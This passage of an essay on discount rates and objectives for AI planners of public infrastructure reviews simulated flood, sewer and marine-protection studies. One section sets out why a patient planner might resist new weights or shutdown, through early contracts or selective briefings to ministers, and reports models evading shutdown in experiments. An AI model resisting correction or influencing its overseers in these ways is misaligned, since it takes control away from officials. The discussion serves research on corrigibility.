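| Every 30 steps | plays once in 30 | 3.19 |
| Never | plays once, then works for ever | 3.20 |

Committing for only ten steps keeps 95% of the value of permanent commitment. The right interval for a public planner would depend on how quickly evidence and values change and how much it costs to abandon half-finished projects. Britain plans to review its discount rate every five years, which is reasonable for a rate based partly on growth forecasts, but a reservoir that takes 15 years to build would go through three reviews. At each one, the planner should report whether it would change its plan because of new evidence, because officials had chosen new weights, or only because time had passed, since only the first two are good reasons to stop building.

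### Would a running planner accept new weights?

Staff can easily change the weights of a program that schedules repairs by editing a setting and rerunning the program, which has no way to interfere. A more capable planner might be able to predict a review of its weights and influence it, for example by signing contracts early or choosing what to tell ministers. Its current objective could give it a reason to resist changes in this way.

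Suppose a planner with γ = 0.995 and yearly steps intends to build the £4bn epidemic reserve in ten years, to save an expected £10bn 50 years later. It values the reserve at a net £3.6bn today. If ministers are about to replace its γ with 0.95, it can predict that the reserve will never be built, so spending up to £3.6bn to prevent the change would improve its score. An impatient planner with γ = 0.95 could also have a reason to resist a change to 0.995, because it would value building the reserve at a net loss of £1.9bn today. The patient planner's amount is larger mainly because it discounts the effects of the change less.

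*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, argues more generally that keeping options open tends to be the best policy across many possible objectives. Suppose that accepting a change leads to one fixed outcome, while avoiding it lets the agent choose among three others. If somebody assigned rewards to the four outcomes at random, the best outcome would have a 75% chance of being one of those three. An agent that looks far ahead cares mostly about where it ends up, so it would usually avoid the change. With γ near zero, the agent would care about little beyond the next step, so the three later options would give it hardly any reason to avoid the change.

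But impatience is not a complete safeguard. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), suggests that impatient agents may tend to seek short-term power, while patient agents seek long-term power. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the argument to agents that choose imperfectly, if changing their settings can direct them towards many different outcomes.

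The philosopher Elliott Thornley's version concerns a shutdown button. Thorstad (2026) sets out its assumptions in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The agent can leave the button alone, make somebody less likely to press it, or make that more likely. Thornley assumes that the agent:

- ranks any two options the same way whatever else is available, and ranks all its options consistently
- prefers a higher chance of a better result, and doesn't mind shifting probability between results it likes equally
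- plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards
- doesn't care in itself whether it has interfered with the button.

Under these assumptions, an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers what happens after shutdown. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), Thornley's theorems show that some agents would do this even if they had to give something up, and that patience can strengthen the incentive. Replacing a planner's weights is different from shutting it down, but the same reasoning applies if the planner can compare its futures under the old and new weights.

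The last assumption is the easiest to reject. Developers could try to build a planner that treats interference as bad in itself. A fixed penalty would have to exceed anything the planner could gain by interfering, so the £3.6bn planner would need a larger penalty than the £1.9bn one. A ban on interference would avoid that calculation, but somebody would have to define interference well enough to cover early contracts and selective briefings.

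Thorstad also distinguishes what an agent wants in general from what it wants once somebody has made a request. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when asked. A planner might prefer its old weights until ministers publish new ones, and then follow those. Designers could build this by scoring each year with the weights in force that year. But the planner could then gain by influencing the choice of weights. If its reward included λK and its reserves were full, persuading officials to raise λ would increase its score without protecting anybody.

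In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad objects that an agent need not pursue everything that would help it reach a goal. Most people could use more money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. This is a good reply to anyone who treats resistance as inevitable, but it is more reassuring about an AI system that has learned to value honesty and obedience than about a planner whose only goal is measured in pounds. Turner's random rewards are also a poor guide to any particular planner, since developers choose objectives deliberately.

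Experiments so far provide little evidence about long-term planning. Thorstad describes a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 AI models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply, so it may have come partly from confusing instructions. But the tasks were short, the models are no longer the most capable, and nobody was changing the models' objectives, so the study can't show whether patience makes a planner harder to revise.

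Giving up time consistency doesn't remove the danger either. The procrastinating agent expects its later selves to play forever, which is worth 1.00, but it would prefer them to work from tomorrow, which is worth 3.20. It would gain 2.20 by forcing them to work. A planner that used historical discounting could have a similar reason to lock in its plans before later generations gained influence.

For most public planning, a simpler design is safer. The planner uses one published discount factor for everybody, plans as if the current weights were permanent, and recalculates after each review. Because the planner doesn't model the review, it has no reason to influence the outcome. The constant discount factor also prevents procrastination. However, the planner will sometimes start projects that the next review cancels, so officials would have to approve any that are expensive to reverse.

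### Tests of consistency and control

Researchers could find out whether people want a consistent planner by letting them revise real decisions. In Jackson and Yariv's lab experiments (*Present bias and collective dynamic choice in the lab*), three quarters of people who chose on behalf of a group showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. Millner and Heal object that the participants made only one-off choices between fixed plans. In a better test, participants would choose a plan, researchers would pay the group its first instalment, and participants would then choose again between the remaining payments. If most kept to the original plan, that would support carrying the weights forward, whereas if most started afresh even with the same group members, that would support time invariance. Repeating the test with new members in the second round would show whether people think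 later generations should have a fresh say.

To choose how often to review a planner, a government could simulate its past investment decisions under different review intervals, using the discount rates and forecasts that officials had at each date. It could then compare the value lost by cancelling projects with the value lost by continuing bad ones. If five-year and ten-year reviews gave similar results, the choice between them would hardly matter.

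Examiners need to test directly whether a planner resists new weights. They could run the same planner many times in a realistic simulation, announce a coming change of weights in half of the runs, and give it ways to obstruct the change, such as signing long contracts or leaving facts out of a briefing. They would repeat this with several discount factors and with changes in both directions. If the planner obstructed more at higher discount factors (γ) after the announcement, Thornley's argument about patience would apply to real planners. If it behaved the same with and without the announcement, even when it had little to lose by obstructing and showed no sign of recognising a test, officials would have good reason to trust it with decisions that outlast their time in office.

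## How much the choice of objective changes what AI planners do

A planner's weights are worth arguing about only if different weights lead to different plans. If a sea wall is worth building at every reasonable discount rate, a better sea-level forecast will help more than a better theory of what we owe to later generations. Experiments with AI planners for floods, sewers and nature reserves give some evidence on whether forecasts or weights matter more, though nearly all of it comes from simulations.

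### Learning from a rising sea

Feng, Lin and colleagues, in *Reinforcement learning-based adaptive strategies for climate change adaptation*, trained a planner to protect Manhattan from flooding until 2100. Every ten years it observes how far the sea has risen and decides whether to raise a sea wall, aiming to minimize the total of building costs and expected flood damage. Technology Networks' *AI Method Brings Down Cost of New York Flood Defenses* describes two of the methods the planner was compared with. In one, engineers build a wall once, for a historic 100-year flood plus a projected rise in the sea. In the other, they raise the wall over time according to projections.

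The learned strategy had an expected cost 6% to 36% lower than that of the older methods under moderate carbon emissions, and 9% to 77% lower under high emissions. Letting the planner also flood-proof buildings and move people out of low-lying areas saved a further 5% under moderate emissions and 15% under high emissions. The learned strategy was also better at limiting rare, extreme losses, and it lost less when the sea-level projections were biased. Feng and colleagues also found that preparing for the worst is more worthwhile when the strategy can adapt, probably because a planner that first prepares for the worst can stop raising the wall if the sea rises slowly.

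These gains come from learning, because the comparison is between planning methods, not discount rates. A different rate could still change which wall is best. Technology Networks explains the measure of cost with a $10m wall that allows $50m of damage and a $30m wall that allows $15m. The larger wall costs less in total, at $45m against $60m. But if all the damage came 50 years later and the planner discounted it at 4%, the smaller wall would be cheaper, at $17m against $32m. The smaller wall is cheaper at any rate above about 1.1%.

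A discount rate of 4% is realistic. *Using Direct Policy Search to Identify Robust Strategies* (2017), another study of coastal defences, used this rate because it was broadly consistent with other economic analyses of climate change. It also found that using new observations could drastically reduce costs. It left the effect of other discount rates and risk premiums to later work.

### One city, two objectives

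In 2011 a cloudburst flooded Copenhagen and did an estimated 6bn Danish kroner (DKK) of damage. *Artificial Intelligence for Climate Adaptation* (Costa, Vandervoort and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for the city's centre, divided into 29 zones. Each year from 2024 to 2100, the planner observes the road damage, travel delays and cancelled trips in every zone, and how well existing drainage still works. In each zone it can do nothing or add one of seven measures, such as a storage tank or a soakaway, which lets water drain into the ground. It minimises the total cost of road damage, delays, cancelled trips, construction and maintenance. Each year has one rainstorm, drawn from projections for mild, intermediate or severe climate change.

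In the intermediate climate, doing nothing cost about 22% more than the learned policy, and choosing measures at random cost about five times as much. Both are weak baselines, and a stronger one, which searched for the best fixed schedule, came within about 3% of the learned policy's cost on smaller versions of the problem.

The researchers then tested each policy in climates it had not been trained for. The table gives the total cost in billions of kroner. (The published totals are ten times as large, but the separate costs in the same paper add up to these figures.)

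| Climate used in training | Mild climate | Intermediate climate | Severe climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10.7 | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| Intermediate | 10.7 | 10.8 | 10.9 |
| Severe | 11.0 | 11.1 | 11.3 |

In Costa and colleagues' results, the policy trained for a severe climate did worst in all three climates, including the severe one. This contradicts their conclusion that pessimistic training produces more resilient strategies. If training had found the best policy for a severe climate, the other two could not have beaten it there. The training method probably fell short, by as much as the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

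In an earlier experiment with the same framework, Costa, Vandervoort and colleagues (*Climate Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) changed the objective and kept the climate fixed. They trained one planner to minimise the five economic costs. They trained a second to weigh building and maintenance costs against an index of quality of life, which measures how many shops, services and other amenities people can reach, and to ignore road damage, delays and cancelled trips. The first planner spent DKK 2.1bn by 2100, while the second spent DKK 20bn, acted more than five times as often and spread its spending more evenly across the city.

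By comparison, moving from a mild to a severe climate in the 2026 experiments raised spending on new measures from DKK 1.7bn to 3.3bn, so the choice of objective changed spending much more than the choice of climate did. But the size of the gap depends on how many kroner the researchers assigned to a point on the index, and they tried only one value. With a weight of zero on quality of life, the second planner would have spent nothing, so some weight between zero and the one they used would presumably have led it to spend about as much as the first. The experiment shows that the choice of what to count can matter a great deal, but not how much later years should count.

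### When the weights have little to act on

In some problems, changing the weights could hardly alter the plan. Fard and Yuan (2025), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints*, planned five years of sewer cleaning for a town in Ontario. Their planner observes the condition of each area's sewers, the year and the money left. It chooses a budget for the year and then which areas to flush, and its reward is the average condition of the network. The sewers in the model wear out, but there are no storms or other shocks.

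The town can spend $500,000 in total and between $95,000 and $105,000 in any year. These limits mostly settle how much people pay now, so a more patient planner could shift only a few thousand dollars from one year to another. The planner still decides which areas wait for cleaning. In the best plan for the ten-area network, the second-largest area, which has more than a fifth of the pipes, gets no cleaning in five years.

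This small network is useful because the researchers could check all of its roughly 2.2 million affordable plans and find the best one. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 5 is failure, the best plan gives an average condition of 1.469. The new planner averaged 1.472 over 100 training runs, and an older method, deep Q-learning, averaged 1.474. With 20 areas, the new planner averaged 1.54 and deep Q-learning 1.81. Both methods had the same objective, so the difference came entirely from how well they optimized it.

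Weights on risk can have just as little effect on what a planner does. In *Beyond Expected Value*, Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues (2026) trained planners to choose which parts of New Zealand's seas to protect. The planner receives maps of where 583 species can live, now and under a future climate, along with how threatened each species is. It picks 50 cells of the map at a time until it has protected 17,000. Its reward compares the ecological value of the chosen cells with the average value of those still available. Each simulated run has different random disturbances, which represent events such as marine heatwaves.

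The researchers compared a planner that learned from all its simulated runs with one that learned only from the worst quarter of its runs, a form of conditional value at risk.

| Planner | Near threatened | Vulnerable | Endangered | Critically endangered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 86 | 30 | 12 | 60 |
| Learns from all runs | 28 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Learns from the worst quarter | 20 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

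Quintero Ossa and colleagues report that the risk-sensitive rule did not help, but the results in the table are mixed. The risk-sensitive planner left two more species endangered but fewer in the two milder categories. These differences may mean little, because each row comes from a single training run and the risk-sensitive planner used twice as many episodes per update.

When they tested each finished planner against ten different sets of disturbances, the counts never changed. They explain that the disturbances were too mild to move any species from one category to another, and that there was only one climate scenario. The worst quarter of outcomes therefore looked like the average, so a cautious planner had nothing extra to guard against. This result doesn't show whether caution would help in a world with severe shocks.

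*GNN-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Coastal Emergency Response under Extreme Water Levels* (Sano, Casagrande and colleagues, 2026) describes a storm planner for the Lido, an island that shelters Venice from the sea, and replays real hourly tide records from 1983 to 2024. Over 24 hours, the planner monitors water levels, roads and shelters, and decides when to place sandbags, close roads, open shelters or evacuate people. It gives every hour equal weight. An hour someone spends evacuated from a zone that isn't flooded counts one fifth as much as an hour someone spends in a flooded zone, and using emergency crews carries a small penalty.

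In 18 storm periods not used in training, the planner left an average of 262 person-hours of exposure to flooding, compared with 2,424 under the city's mandatory actions alone and 308 under a simple rule that places sandbags once, when the 12-hour forecast reaches 120 cm. The planner and the rule had identical outcomes in 16 of the 18 periods, and the researchers count the result as a tie.

The planner avoided 46 more person-hours of flooding than the rule but caused 286 more person-hours of needless evacuation, so which one scores better depends on the weight given to evacuation. Leaving crew costs aside, the rule scores slightly better if an hour of evacuation counts one fifth as much as an hour of flooding, and the planner scores better if it counts one tenth. Both score far better than the mandatory actions at either weight. Whether residents got sandbags in time mattered far more to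 them than the exact weight on evacuation.

### Economic planners and shifting weights

The AI Economist, built in 2020 by Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce, is the best-known attempt to plan a whole economy this way. Simulated workers gathered materials, traded and built houses, while a planner observed their incomes and set a tax rate for each income bracket. The planner's reward was equality multiplied by productivity. Its reported result was 16% better than that of a tax formula based on the work of economist Emmanuel Saez. High earners bore most of the tax burden. The simulated economy faced no disasters, so the planner gained nothing by holding reserves.

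Later projects added harder choices between present and future. In 2021 the Salesforce team simulated American Covid policy. States chose how strictly to close businesses, and the federal government chose subsidies. In RICE-N, a 2022 simulation based on one of Nordhaus's climate models, regions of the world negotiated over emissions cuts. Its main purpose was to test negotiation rules, not discount rates. Researchers have since used language models to play both the workers and the tax planner.

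Some newer systems change their own weights. *Entropy-Constrained Strategy Optimization in Urban Floods* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes language models that direct traffic and emergency tasks during simulated floods. Their objective combines flood depth, travel time, failed tasks and successful arrivals, with starting weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The system adjusts these weights according to its recent performance. This may help it respond to a fast-moving flood, but it makes the score hard to interpret, because the score can improve when the weights shift towards whatever is already going well. A public planner that worked this way would also be using weights that nobody had chosen.

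### The weight that nobody varied

| Study | Who bears the burden now | How resilience enters the objective | Weight on later rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, Manhattan | people who pay for the wall or have to move | flood damage avoided | not compared in the main results |
| Costa and colleagues, Copenhagen | people who pay for drainage | flood costs avoided | value of γ not listed |
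| Fard and Yuan, Ontario | ratepayers and areas that wait for cleaning | no separate term | five years count equally |
| Quintero Ossa and colleagues, New Zealand | people who fish in protected areas | worst quarter of outcomes, in one version | steps have no dates |
| Sano and colleagues, Venice | people evacuated needlessly | exposure to flooding avoided | 24 hours count equally |

None of these results compares different weights on later years, so we cannot tell from them how much that weight matters. It could hardly have mattered in the Ontario and Venice studies, because their horizons are so short. In the New Zealand study, a discount factor could not express a judgement about future generations unless someone first decided how many years the 340 steps represent.

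The Copenhagen planner plans 77 years ahead. Costa and colleagues list many of its training settings but neither report nor justify a γ. They used Stable-Baselines3, a software library that sets γ to 0.99 for this training method unless the programmer changes it. If they kept this default, the planner discounted at about 1% a year.

Suppose a permanent drain costs DKK 100m and prevents DKK 2m of damage every year for 77 years. Without discounting, it saves DKK 154m. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, the saving is worth DKK 108m, so the planner builds the drain. With γ = 0.97, it is worth only DKK 60m, so the planner doesn't. The discount factor, which researchers left out of their list of settings, could therefore determine which streets flood.

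Even a published formula can leave the weight on future costs unclear. *The economically optimal mix and timing of coastal adaptation in Europe* minimises the sum of expected costs multiplied by βᵗ and calls β the discount rate, but β can only be a discount factor in that formula. If a programmer took the description literally and entered a rate of 3% as 0.03, costs one time step later would keep 3% of their weight.

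The evidence so far suggests that developers should first check what the planner counts, whether it can learn, and whether its training includes severe shocks. The discount rate can still matter, because an ordinary rate can reverse a decision, as in the example of the two sea walls. Researchers haven't yet tested how often that happens in realistic plans.

### From simulation to use

None of these studies reports a planner that has controlled real spending or a real emergency response. The Copenhagen project has the closest ties to government. Costa, Vandervoort and colleagues (2026, *Learning long term climate-resilient transport adaptation pathways*) worked with the city's officials and are adapting the framework for Esbjerg, Odense and the Paris region's transport operator. They describe it as a tool for exploring possible plans rather than choosing one, and warn that it can overlook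 effects on vulnerable groups unless someone adds them to the model.

The other projects use real data but don't direct real decisions. Feng and colleagues only simulated choices about a flood barrier for Manhattan, parts of which are under construction. Fard and Yuan used records of real sewers. Sano and colleagues plan to have emergency staff assess their planner's advice next. Quintero Ossa and colleagues note that turning a recommended map into protected waters takes legal and political work that their model leaves out.

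Human review could reduce the effect of a bad weight, because officials may reject a plan that looks unreasonable. But if all the plans they see use the same discount rate, they may not notice its effect. Researchers could measure this by showing one group of officials plans made with a single discount rate and another group plans made with several, then comparing their choices.

### An experiment that would settle it

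Researchers could test how much the weights matter by running one planner on one model of a city and changing one setting at a time. A flood model like Copenhagen's would suit this because its horizon is long and its code is public. The model would need to include a stock of repair crews, pumps and spare parts, so that recovery depended on what the planner had kept in reserve.

| What changes | Settings |
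|---|---|
| Discount rate | 0%, 1.5%, 3%, 5.5% |
| Risk rule | average cost, average of the worst 10% of futures, average of the worst 1% |
| Resilience | no separate weight, a weighted term for reserves, a requirement to recover from losing half the crews |
| Climate in training | mild, intermediate, severe |

There are 108 combinations. Training each one ten times, to separate real effects from luck, would take 1,080 runs. Fard and Yuan's smallest problem took between four and seven minutes a run, so a version of that size would need three to five days on one computer. A full city would take far longer. (A planner that used minimax regret would have to train on all three climates at once, and could be a separate entry.)

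The small version should come first anyway, because researchers can calculate its best plans exactly. Without those plans to compare against, they might mistake poor training for the effect of a weight, as may have happened with Copenhagen's severe climate. They should also check that the shocks are large enough for a risk rule to matter. If the worst 10% of futures cost about the same as the average, as in the New Zealand study, comparing risk rules would be pointless.

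Researchers should score every plan by every combination of discount rate and risk rule, in every climate, because each planner would look best if scored only by its own objective. They could then work out how much worse a plan does when one of its assumptions is wrong. Suppose that planning with a 5.5% discount rate when 1.5% is right typically makes the result 2% worse, while planning for a mild climate when a severe one arrives makes it 20% worse. A government should then put its effort into climate forecasts and worry less about the rate. If the figures were reversed, settling the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus over the discount rate would matter more than building a better rainfall model.

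The last stage would use shocks that were not in any planner's training: a storm heavier than any before, two storms in a week, a power cut that stops the pumps, or an illness that keeps most of the repair crews at home. As in the Venice study, the researchers should set their test for success before seeing any results. They should report what people paid in each decade, how much service each district lost and how long it took to recover.

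Plans with larger reserves will probably do better in these tests because they cost more. A fair test would compare plans that spend the same amount, one because it must meet a recovery requirement and the other because it uses a low discount rate or a cautious risk rule. If plans with the recovery requirement lost less service in shocks that nobody had listed, that would be good evidence for giving resilience a separate place in the objective. If both did equally well, the economists who treat resilience as insurance would have the better case, and a planner could do without the requirement.
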